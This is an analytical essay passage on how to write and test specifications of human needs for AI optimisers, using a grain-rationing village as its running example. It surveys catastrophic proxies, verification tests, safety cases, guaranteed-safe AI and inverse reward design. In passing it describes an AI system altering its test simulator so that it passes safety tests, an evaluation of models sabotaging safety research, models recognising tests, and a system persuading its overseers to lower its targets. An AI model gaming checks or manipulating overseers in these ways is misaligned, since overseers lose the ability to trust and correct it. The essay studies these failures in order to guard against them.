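In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states. True value, *f*, and the proxy both run from 0 to 1. A proxy is catastrophic if unlimited optimisation always brings true value down to its lowest level, whatever the optimiser's method and starting point. The researchers accept a proxy if it disagrees with *f* in at most a share *β* of states. When *f* takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass if and only if

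$$\beta \ge \frac{\text{number of perfect states}+1}{\text{number of states}}$$

where a perfect state is one that people value at exactly 1.

This is because the proxy can't score anything above 1. If it correctly scores a perfect state 1, no state can score higher, so some optimiser might choose it. A catastrophic proxy therefore has to score every perfect state too low and the worst state high enough to rank first. If one of 1,000 states is perfect, two mistakes are enough, and *β* is 0.002. If 300 are perfect, it takes 301 mistakes, and *β* is 0.301.

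If no state is perfect, a single mistake is enough to make a proxy rank the worst state highest. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. A proxy that gets the first three right but scores the crash at 1 is wrong about only one setting in four, yet it ranks the crash highest. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so a proxy could match people's values on all but one in a million and still make the same error.

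This seems encouraging for needs, because they can be fully met, and many different states could meet everyone's needs and so be perfect. If 30 per cent of a million states are perfect, about ten random test cases without a failure would be enough to rule out a catastrophic specification with 95 per cent confidence. If only one state is perfect, it would take about 1.5 million. A specification of wants, in which more is always better, may have only one best state or none.

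The village shows two limits to this argument. It is short of grain, so no way of sharing the grain can meet every need, and a single mistake is enough to remove the protection that needs would otherwise provide. That protection exists only where there is enough to meet the needs.

The other limit is that a proxy counts as catastrophic only if every optimiser fails. A specification that only adds up shortfalls gives its top score both to a village where everyone has 100 units and to an empty village. It isn't catastrophic by this definition because some optimisers would choose the well-fed village, even though an optimiser that breaks ties by saving resources would choose the empty one.

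In the finite model, even the smallest difference between proxy and true value counts as a disagreement, and hardly any real specification would match people's values that exactly. Cross and colleagues therefore consider a more realistic, continuous world and ignore differences up to a tolerance *α*. A proxy passes if the probability that it differs from the true value by more than *α* is below *β*. They prove that for every continuous true value and every *α* and *β* above zero, however small, a catastrophic proxy can pass.

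They show how to build a proxy that passes the test but gives the worst state the highest score. The proxy copies the true values but lowers the highest ones by less than the test's tolerance, so every perfect state scores just under 1 and the difference doesn't count as an error. A narrow spike then raises the worst state's score to exactly 1. The spike can be so narrow that random test cases almost never land on it, but a strong enough optimiser will find it. In this model, the number of perfect states doesn't matter, because the tolerance allows the proxy to lower all their scores without failing the test.

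Tests can miss a faulty region even if it isn't very narrow. Suppose a state consists of ten indicators, and the specification is wrong only where every indicator lies within a certain fifth of its range. If the test cases are spread evenly and the indicators vary independently, the faulty region contains about one case in ten million. A test of 3,000 random cases would miss it 99.97 per cent of the time.

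Adding the worst state to the test helps only a little. The specification would then have to score that state correctly, but the spike could move to a state right beside it, so the result could still be arbitrarily close to the worst.

### Every need on the list, but the wrong trade-offs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed what happens when a proxy leaves out something people care about. Cross and colleagues also consider a proxy that includes every attribute people care about but trades them off at the wrong rates. Its score, like true value, rises whenever any attribute rises.

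Such a proxy guarantees that the optimiser will end up on the frontier, the set of states where nothing can improve unless something else gets worse, so it won't waste resources. But it could end up anywhere on the frontier. Some proxy of this kind pushes true value down to *η* or below if and only if at least one state on the frontier is worth *η* or less to people. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI system optimises for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

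Suppose ten workers in the village can either farm or nurse. With *a* farmers and *b* nurses, the true value is (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1), so having some of both is much better. The best plan has five of each and a true value of 36. The specification uses *a* + 0.99*b*, which includes both needs and gives them nearly equal weight. Under it, the plan with the highest score is ten farmers and no nurses, which has a true value of only 11. That is the lowest of any plan that puts all ten to work, though better than leaving everyone idle, which has a true value of 1.

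If needs don't substitute for one another, as Gough claims, states that meet one need and neglect the rest are very bad. Many of those states are on the frontier, so wrong weights could cause great harm.

Thresholds reduce the danger here too. Suppose the village needs four farmers and four nurses, and the specification stops rewarding each after four. Every best-scoring plan includes at least four of each, whatever the weights. If the need and the thresholds rise to six of each, there aren't enough workers, and the specification gives its highest score to six farmers and four nurses. That plan is worth 35, almost as much as the best. If they rise to ten or more of each, the highest score again goes to ten farmers and no nurses. The weights therefore matter most in a severe shortage, so a team should test them under those conditions.

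Cross and colleagues stress that their results show only that catastrophic proxies exist. They describe the spiked proxy as "not particularly natural", and they expect most natural proxies to do well under a strict test. To estimate how likely a catastrophe is, they would need to know how likely each proxy is to be produced. They consider assuming that simpler proxies are more likely, since some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, so one can make a given proxy as likely or unlikely as one wants by choosing the language.

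P₂ is a very simple formula, yet it rewards the death of the poorest villager. It does so without an isolated spike at the worst state, which people seem unlikely to write into a formula anyway. Simple formulas are easier to check by hand, and this is a better reason to prefer them than any general tendency to be safe.

### How much information a safe specification must contain

Marklund and colleagues calculate how much an objective has to convey about people's values before a very capable optimiser can pursue it safely. If *I* is this amount of information in bits, their bound is

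$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{b}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-b}\right]$$

*V* is the safety threshold, the expected true value below which the result counts as a catastrophe. *b* is a baseline, roughly the true value that results from optimising an objective unrelated to what people want. *p* is the attainability. Each outcome has some chance that a capable optimiser could bring it about, averaged over the environments the optimiser might face, and *p* is the highest of these averages.

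If *V* is 0.5, *b* is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million, the bracket is about 3.98 and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. For comparison, a ranking of four answers contains at most 4.6 bits, so OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people, with at most 20 rankings each, could supply at most about 92,000 bits.

Attainability has by far the largest effect on the bound. Lowering *b* to one in a million raises it only to about 9 million bits, but lowering *p* to one in a billion raises it to 4 billion bits.

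The bound is so high because whoever writes an objective doesn't know what will be possible when the optimiser acts. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Every outcome gets one of a million labels at random, and only outcomes with one particular label turn out to be attainable. The objective has to lead to a good outcome whichever label that is, so in effect it must contain a million contingency plans of about 4 bits each.

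The calculation assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. This is false for needs, since a village where everyone has 101 units of grain is about as good as one where everyone has 100. If true value depended only on whether everyone had at least 100 units, a single sentence would specify it for every possible outcome.

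Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer a partial answer. They group outcomes into cells, so that all outcomes in a cell have the same value but different cells are still independent. The same bound then holds, except that *p* is now the chance of reaching some outcome in the cell. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound stays at 4 million bits.

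The bound depends mostly on that last assumption. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63 per cent, and the bound falls to about 6 bits. Meeting a need probably lies somewhere between these two cases. Villagers can be well fed on wheat, rice or potatoes, and a disease that kills one crop may spare the others, but a drought could destroy them all.

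On the other hand, 6 bits would be far too few for a real specification. The bound doesn't count the information needed to sort outcomes into cells, because the theorem assumes the optimiser already has it. Somebody has to specify, for example, that a store of mouldy grain and a store of edible grain belong in different cells. Making distinctions like this is a large part of writing a needs specification.

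The bound is therefore weak evidence that a safe specification must be enormous, but it does explain why fixing faults one at a time may never be enough. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually rule out a particular failure once someone has found it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list. Rewarding a system for passing tests can also create a new failure. In their electricity grid example, the system is rewarded in part for passing simulated safety tests, so it alters the simulator.

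### When a short test is enough

Some tests prove that a specification is safe for a limited job. Suppose the optimiser can only hand out the village's 30 units in blocks of ten to the four poor villagers. There are 20 ways to do this, and people can consider every one. If they agree with the specification's first choice, and their judgment is sound, the specification is safe for this job. But if the optimiser makes the same decision every month for a year, there are about four quadrillion possible plans, which is far too many for people to consider.

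According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), behavioural tests with enough coverage can put bounds on how often a system complies within the tested conditions, but they don't measure what it does outside them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a proof that finite observations can't generally certify a system over an unlimited range of inputs. It adds that some restricted systems and properties may still be easy to verify.

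For larger problems, it would be enough to know that the specification is nearly right everywhere. If its score differs from true value by at most *e* in every state, even a perfect optimiser loses at most 2*e*, because the specification can underrate the best state by at most *e* and overrate the chosen one by at most *e*. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for sequences of decisions, in which the permitted error shrinks as the distant future counts for more. No random sample can establish such a limit, because the error could spike between the sampled cases.

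Brown and colleagues also show that a few well-chosen questions can sometimes replace a huge number of random ones. They compare this to a driving test. A robot passes if it would always do what is best under the human's reward function.

In one example, a robot has to cross an island. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for each step on land and 50 for each step in the water. Two questions are enough to check any robot that meets the test's assumptions: whether it would rather go to the goal than cross more land, and whether it would rather cross land than water. Each answer limits the values the robot could be assigning to the goal, land and water. All the values consistent with both correct answers lead to the best behaviour everywhere on the island.

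They also show that if the tester can build any environment and see everything the robot would do in it, two environments are enough to establish that the robot is approximately aligned in infinitely many others with the same states and the same human reward function.

These results depend on strong assumptions, including that the robot is rational, meaning that it consistently maximises some reward function. A tester can then use a few answers to predict how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. Without this assumption, a tester who can only watch the robot's actions can never be certain, because a robot that acts at random may do the right thing every time by chance. If half the available actions are right, such a robot passes a ten-question test about once in a thousand attempts.

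For the island test, the robot and the human must also describe the world by the same features, and their reward functions must be weighted sums of those features. If medical care isn't one of the features, the test will have no question about it.

Finally, the tester has to know the true reward function, and a team testing a needs specification doesn't know it. The team could read the robot's weights from the published formula, but to choose the questions and mark the answers, it would also need a correct formula for how good each state is for people. If it had one, it would use that as the specification instead of running the test.

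The team could try to infer the true reward function from people's choices. Brown and colleagues did this in a driving simulation, where the tester learned only which of two routes a person preferred. When a simulated person answered from an exact reward function, the best tests classified every robot correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, the test was right 72 per cent of the time. Driving preferences are also a fairly easy case, because people can see both routes. When villagers have adapted to deprivation, their choices may not reflect what they need.

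The method is more promising for detecting the other kind of fault, where a system doesn't follow its specification. The specification is then the known reward function, so the team can choose the questions and mark the answers. It could ask a trained system whether it prefers ten deliveries that rot in a leaking store or five that stay dry. If the specification counts the grain a villager holds, a system that prefers the ten deliveries isn't pursuing it. Preferring the five is evidence that the system follows the specification only as far as the rationality assumption holds. A trained system may not pursue one consistent goal, and it may recognise the question as a test.

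## Assembling evidence that a specification is adequate

The village only needs to know whether the specification is adequate for one particular job. Nobody can show that a specification is safe for every optimiser in every situation.

### Adequate for what

A specification is adequate if an AI of stated power, optimising it in a stated domain, leaves people acceptably well off by their true needs. Anyone who claims that a specification is adequate has to state what the AI can do, what it manages, how long it will run, and whether people can correct it. Each of these affects how much evidence the claim requires.

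The villagers can read every plan if the system can only divide 30 units of grain in blocks of ten, but once it can also run the clinic and edit the ledger, the evidence has to cover plans that nobody will read.

A wider domain includes more needs and more people. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when people use a system millions of times, and that one failure can spread if systems copy themselves.

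Risk also accumulates over time. If an optimised specification does serious harm in one month out of a thousand, the risk over ten years is 11 per cent. To keep the ten-year risk at 1 per cent, the monthly rate has to stay below about 0.008 per cent. By the 3/*n* rule for random cases, showing this takes about 36,000 cases without serious harm, compared with 300 to show a 1 per cent risk over a single month. This calculation assumes that the tenth year resembles the test cases as closely as the first does.

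The option of correcting a specification later reduces the evidence needed beforehand only if people notice the fault, can stop the system, and can undo the damage. If the council can replace mouldy grain within a week, people eat bad food for a week at most. Nobody can undo a death, so the evidence that a specification has no deadly faults has to be strong before the AI optimises it.

The team also has to write the claim down before testing. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that people can describe almost any harmful outcome as unintended after the fact. A team that hasn't said what it would accept can just as easily call a poor outcome acceptable. For the village, the claim might be:

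> The system can only deliver up to 30 units of grain a month, and the council can stop it at any time. For twelve months, it will leave the poorest villager at least as well fed as the council would have, and nobody will die because of its decisions.

### Which passed tests count

Karl Popper, whose principle about suffering Smart attacked, argued that no number of observations can prove a general scientific theory, while a single contrary one can refute it. In his view, passing a test supports a theory only if the test was a serious attempt to refute it.

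According to the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo, a claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have given a result that fit less well if the claim were false. Passing a test is therefore good evidence for a specification only if a bad specification would probably have failed it.

Suppose the team thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its specification has a serious defect, and that a sound specification would always pass. If 90 per cent of defective specifications would pass too, a pass lowers the chance of a defect only to 47 per cent. If 5 per cent would pass, it lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. (Mayo does without such prior probabilities, but they make the effect easy to see.)

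In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four advanced models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused the tasks. A model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it, so those runs provide little evidence. The other runs are evidence against sabotage to the extent that the same checks would have caught it.

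### Planting defects

Testers can check whether their tests would catch a bad specification by writing some bad ones and running the tests on them. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as replacing "greater than or equal to" with "greater than", and count how many copies fail the tests. A copy that passes usually reveals a gap in the tests.

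For the village, one copy of the specification could leave out medical care, another could count mouldy grain, and a third could drop dead people from the population. The testers shouldn't know which copies have planted defects, and they should get some unaltered copies, which show how often they raise false alarms. Each planted defect has to be serious, because tests haven't failed if they miss a change that makes little difference. Raising α from 2 to 2.1, for example, may hardly change who gets grain.

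Suppose the team plants 20 defects and the tests find 17, or 85 per cent. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 62 to 97 per cent. If the team again starts from a 50 per cent chance of a serious defect, passing every test lowers that chance to 13 per cent at a detection rate of 85 per cent, but only to 28 per cent at a rate of 62 per cent.

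The team should also look at which defects the tests missed. Suppose the three missed defects were the only ones whose harm takes more than a year to appear. The results would then be good evidence that the specification is adequate for a trial of a few months, but very poor evidence that it is adequate for a decade of use.

The same figures also give a rough estimate of how many real defects remain. Suppose the testers also found six real defects in the original specification. If they were as likely to find a real defect as a planted one, the specification had about seven, and about one remains. If they were half as likely, it had about 14, and about eight remain.

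Real defects are probably harder to find than planted ones. People can only plant defects they can imagine, and the testers are likely to imagine the same ones. A planted defect is usually a single change, whereas a real one may come from two reasonable rules that work badly together, such as one that counts only edible grain and one that gives credit for grain people hold. The authors' own checks have also already removed the obvious real defects.

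A team can make the exercise harder by asking outsiders to plant the defects, or by using defects that experts once overlooked. For example, it could alter a copy of the specification so that a poor person's death counts as an improvement, a defect Bourguignon and Fields missed, and give the copy to testers who have never heard of the mortality paradox.

Failures in actual use are another source of tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks produced new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures before restoring limited access. A team specifying human needs could also build tests from its own past failures, though someone may have gone hungry before the team learned of them.

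### The safety case

A safety case brings the evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It has a claim, the evidence, an argument that connects them, and answers to the doubts a critic would raise. A sketch for the village's claim could have one branch for each kind of test:

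| Test | What the branch claims | Evidence | Main doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and indicators | The specification protects every need the system can affect | Interviews, surveys, planted omissions | People may not mention needs they have always met | The system can deliver grain but can't take anything away |
| Derivation by hand | The best monthly plan helps the poorest villager most | The worked-out optimum | The system may have options that nobody listed | Outsiders tried to make it do something else and failed |
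| Computer search | No year of deliveries scores well and harms people | Searches in two separate world models | A stronger planner might find a worse plan | The search used far more computing power than the system has |
| Edge cases | People agree with the rankings, including those of bad outcomes | Varied wording, and cases the team kept back | People may have adapted to hunger | Data on weight and illness support the threshold |
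| Bounded trial | The system follows the specification and people eat better | Three months of independent health checks | Harm may take longer to appear | Monthly checks continue, and the council can stop the system |

The first three answers depend on the system only delivering grain. If the council gives it control of the clinic, all three fail, even though the specification hasn't changed.

The branches can also all miss the same defects. If each of the five tests independently misses 40 per cent of serious defects, only 1 per cent escape them all. But if one serious defect in ten is of a kind that nobody on the team can imagine, no test looks for it, and about 11 per cent escape. Doubling the number of tests would only reduce this to 10 per cent.

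People who write a safety case usually hope to conclude that the system is safe, which can make them careless. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A team can guard against this by paying a separate group to look for flaws in the case.

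### Safety cases in AI so far

AI developers have only recently begun to write safety cases. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of what such arguments might look like, and estimated that a full one could be hundreds of pages long. It thought that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and that a case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

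AISI's *Safety Cases* lists several examples, including a 2025 sketch based on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge their answers. UK AISI's alignment team writes such sketches to find gaps in proposed methods, then turns those gaps into research problems. This seems a better use of an unfinished safety case than using it to approve a system, because the team is looking for reasons the argument might fail.

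OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

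According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of a finished model.

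The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether the guidelines would be enough but thought fully implementing them would be a huge improvement on current practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage. This is OpenAI's own account, and the managers with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model.

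Safety-assurance researchers have their own doubts, and Feakins and colleagues call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. OpenAI's guidelines are also incomplete for a needs specification, because they mainly cover preventing a model from misbehaving. The village also needs an argument that a perfectly obedient model would do people good.

### Limiting the optimiser

If the village's safety case is too weak for the system it wants to use, the village can keep the specification and reduce the optimiser's power, domain or running time until the evidence is sufficient. Quantilisers and the other limits used in trials can stay in place permanently for this purpose.

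OpenAI has proposed something similar for the whole industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would agree on how far AI may surpass human capabilities, and would have to show sufficient safeguards before building anything more powerful. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

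People will be tempted to relax limits because a weaker system may leave villagers hungrier than a stronger one would, and a developer that accepts limits can fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI's answer is common standards, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September 2026 as a reason for them. Common standards would help only if most developers kept to them. Another reason to keep the limits is that the villagers benefit from any system that does better than the council, even if it isn't the best possible.

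The limits need evidence too. OpenAI concluded from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 that developers shouldn't rely only on sandboxing (isolating a model from other computer systems).

### Checking the specification instead of the plan

Guaranteed-safe AI is a more ambitious way to contain a powerful system. The AI must find a plan and prove that the plan satisfies a formal specification in a formal model of the world. A separate, trusted program checks the proof. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Dalrymple (2023) argues that people then need to check only the specification and the concepts it uses, because requirements are usually much simpler than engineering blueprints.

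Dalrymple's specification would rule out catastrophes and add a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, rather than try to cover everything people value. The score would stop rising at a set probability of success, such as 98 per cent, because a system can always make success slightly more likely by gaining more power. A timer would shut the system down, so people could regularly change course.

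The history of P₂ gives good reason to doubt that people can easily check a specification. The formula takes a minute to read and dates from 1984, but Kanbur and Mukherjee's paper on how it rewards the deaths of poor people did not appear until 2003. A supporter could reply that the consequences of "nobody dies because of the deliveries" are easier to see, because it is a condition that a plan either meets or doesn't, whereas P₂ is a score to improve without limit. Dalrymple would also show people simulated outcomes to help them notice conditions they had forgotten.

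Some conditions are hard to write formally. One commenter asked how a specification could rule out an AI driving people insane through persuasion. Dalrymple replied that the AI's proofs would contain no moral arguments, and that penalties for departing from the status quo would steer it away from propaganda. The commenter objected that any useful plan changes the future in countless ways, so the system would need to know which changes to allow.

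Guaranteed-safe AI is still largely a proposal. Dalrymple pointed to existing proofs about neural networks and secure software, but didn't expect current checking methods to scale well. He called the framework for modelling the world the hard part. If a proof gave only a weak guarantee, the system wouldn't release the plan, which would protect the village from it but wouldn't improve the food supply. In November 2026, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* still noted that the guarantees depend on the chosen specification and world model, and that an accurate model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment.

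### Treating the specification as evidence

Another response is to leave the system uncertain about what people need, and to have it treat the written specification as a clue. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out a method for this. They assume that designers choose a reward function because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

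$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*}\cdot\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here *w̃* stands for the weights in the written reward, *w\** for the true weights, and *φ(ξ)* for the features of what a robot does when it optimises *w̃* in those situations. A larger *β* means the designers are better at their job. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible *w\**, given what the designers wrote.

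Suppose the village's designers only ever considered edible grain. In the cases they had in mind, the specification would have worked equally well whether people need "grain" or "edible grain", so the system gives both readings the same probability. It can deliver either 100 units of mouldy grain or 40 units of edible grain. The mouldy grain is worth 100 on the first reading and 0 on the second, an average of 50, while the edible grain is worth 40 on both. A system that maximised the average would therefore deliver the mouldy grain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the system choose the plan with the best worst case, which is the edible grain.

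"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a simulated grid, where a designer rewarded a robot for reaching a target and preferring dirt to grass. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered 5 per cent of each test map. Robots that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, but robots that used inverse reward design largely avoided it. The method also helped when lava looked like a target to one of two sensors, because the robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

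In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and had no indicator for lava. It still avoided the lava when the designer's reward used the raw measurements directly. All methods did worse when the reward used the output of a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target, partly because the program could mistake lava for a target. A needs specification resembles the classifier version, because an indicator that counts units of grain doesn't distinguish edible grain from mouldy grain. The system would need more information than the indicators provide.

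Worst-case planning makes a system avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. The village's system might refuse to plant a new crop that survives drought. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggest asking the designer follow-up questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues had a system ask its designer to choose between possible reward functions, and it did substantially better in new environments than the original method.

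A harder problem is that the true reward has to be among the candidates the system considers, or at least close to one of them. If every candidate leaves out medical care, uncertainty about which one is right will not protect the clinic. The experiment with raw measurements offers a partial answer, because the robot avoided lava without having a concept of it. A system that observed the clinic in enough detail might likewise avoid closing it because nobody had closed a clinic in the training cases. But the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the measurements, and it may not be.

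### Keeping the specification open to revision

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that neither of these responses goes far enough, because no fixed specification can keep an increasingly capable and autonomous system aligned. The argument combines three problems:

- Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to have.
- Human values conflict, and there may be no common scale on which to weigh them.
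- An AI system changes the world it acts in, so the concepts in its specification may stop fitting.

Attempts to solve one of these problems run into the others. For example, a designer could avoid fixed weights by keeping several objectives separate, but the system still has to pick one action, and what the objectives mean may change as it operates.

For Spizzirri, the trap begins when a specification stops responding to the process it governs. Retraining a system every month only replaces one fixed target with a newer one. Making the system uncertain about the target isn't enough either, because its design still assumes that people have some utility function to discover. An open specification would let both the target and the concepts behind it change through continual interaction with people. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for tools with a limited task and outside monitoring, which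 would include a system that only delivers grain.

The AI companion illustrates this argument well. It let people feel close to someone without having a close relationship, and surveying more people with the old questionnaire would not have settled which of the two "relatedness" meant.

The argument is weaker for other needs. A human body will require roughly the same calories whatever an AI does to society, and Gough's distinction between needs and satisfiers already allows the means of meeting a need to change. The evidence from existing systems is also fairly indirect. Spizzirri cites findings that models misbehave more with tools and autonomy than in ordinary evaluations, but this could happen because models fail to follow an adequate specification.

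An open specification may change for the worse. If the system influences the people who revise the specification, it could persuade them to lower the threshold from 100 units to 60 and then meet every need without delivering more grain. Spizzirri acknowledges that an open process might drift or be manipulated, and that checking it is at least as difficult as checking a fixed specification. The reply is that people can observe development and step in when it goes wrong, as they do with children. But observers need a standard to recognise when it has gone wrong, and Spizzirri concedes that this standard could itself become a fixed specification.

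The villagers could instead revise the specification themselves. It would expire after a set period, and the system would stop until they had reviewed the specification. Spizzirri would regard this as a series of fixed specifications, but each would have to work only for a limited time. The villagers would still have to repeat the tests after every important change. If testing takes three months, they can't revise the specification every month without stopping the deliveries or relying on a version they haven't finished testing.
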